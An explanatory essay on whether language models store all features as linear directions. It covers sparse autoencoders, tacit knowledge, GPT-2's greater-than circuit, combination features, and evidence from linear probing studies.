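The strong version of the linear representation hypothesis is that models store all their features as directions. Some work with sparse autoencoders also assumes that a person can understand each direction on its own. Together, these claims imply that a long enough list of directions would describe everything a model does.

One objection is that such a list leaves out the mechanism. A chess program may represent the board internally, but that representation doesn't determine which move to play. Adding a representation of the rules doesn't explain how the program applies them. At some point the program must simply act in the right way. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called this kind of knowledge tacit because the system's behaviour follows a rule that isn't written anywhere in the system. A program that searches through thousands of positions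 may rank one move above another for reasons that it never stores as a single value.

GPT-2's greater-than circuit may be an example of nonlinear representation, since many neurons together implement the rule "later than the start year" and no single neuron does so alone.

A list of learned features can also hide how the model combines them. A model that stores three colours and three shapes separately needs six directions, but an autoencoder with a large enough dictionary could learn nine, one for each combination. Its "red circle" direction could accurately identify red circles without showing that the model represents colour and shape separately. An intermediate value may also have a clear role in a computation but no simple meaning as a property of the text.

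These arguments count against the claim that directions explain everything, but they are not evidence that models store particular features nonlinearly. GPT-2 spreads numeric comparison over many neurons, but each neuron still reads its input with a dot product. Geiger and colleagues list studies of arithmetic, sentiment, factual recall, games, truth and syntax in which linear methods located the relevant variables.

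Those studies assumed linearity, so they show that linear codes are common but not that they are universal. The assumption is still a useful default because tests based on it can fail. Linear maps fit the untrained Pythia models less well than flexible maps did, so a successful linear fit is stronger evidence about a model than a successful flexible fit.
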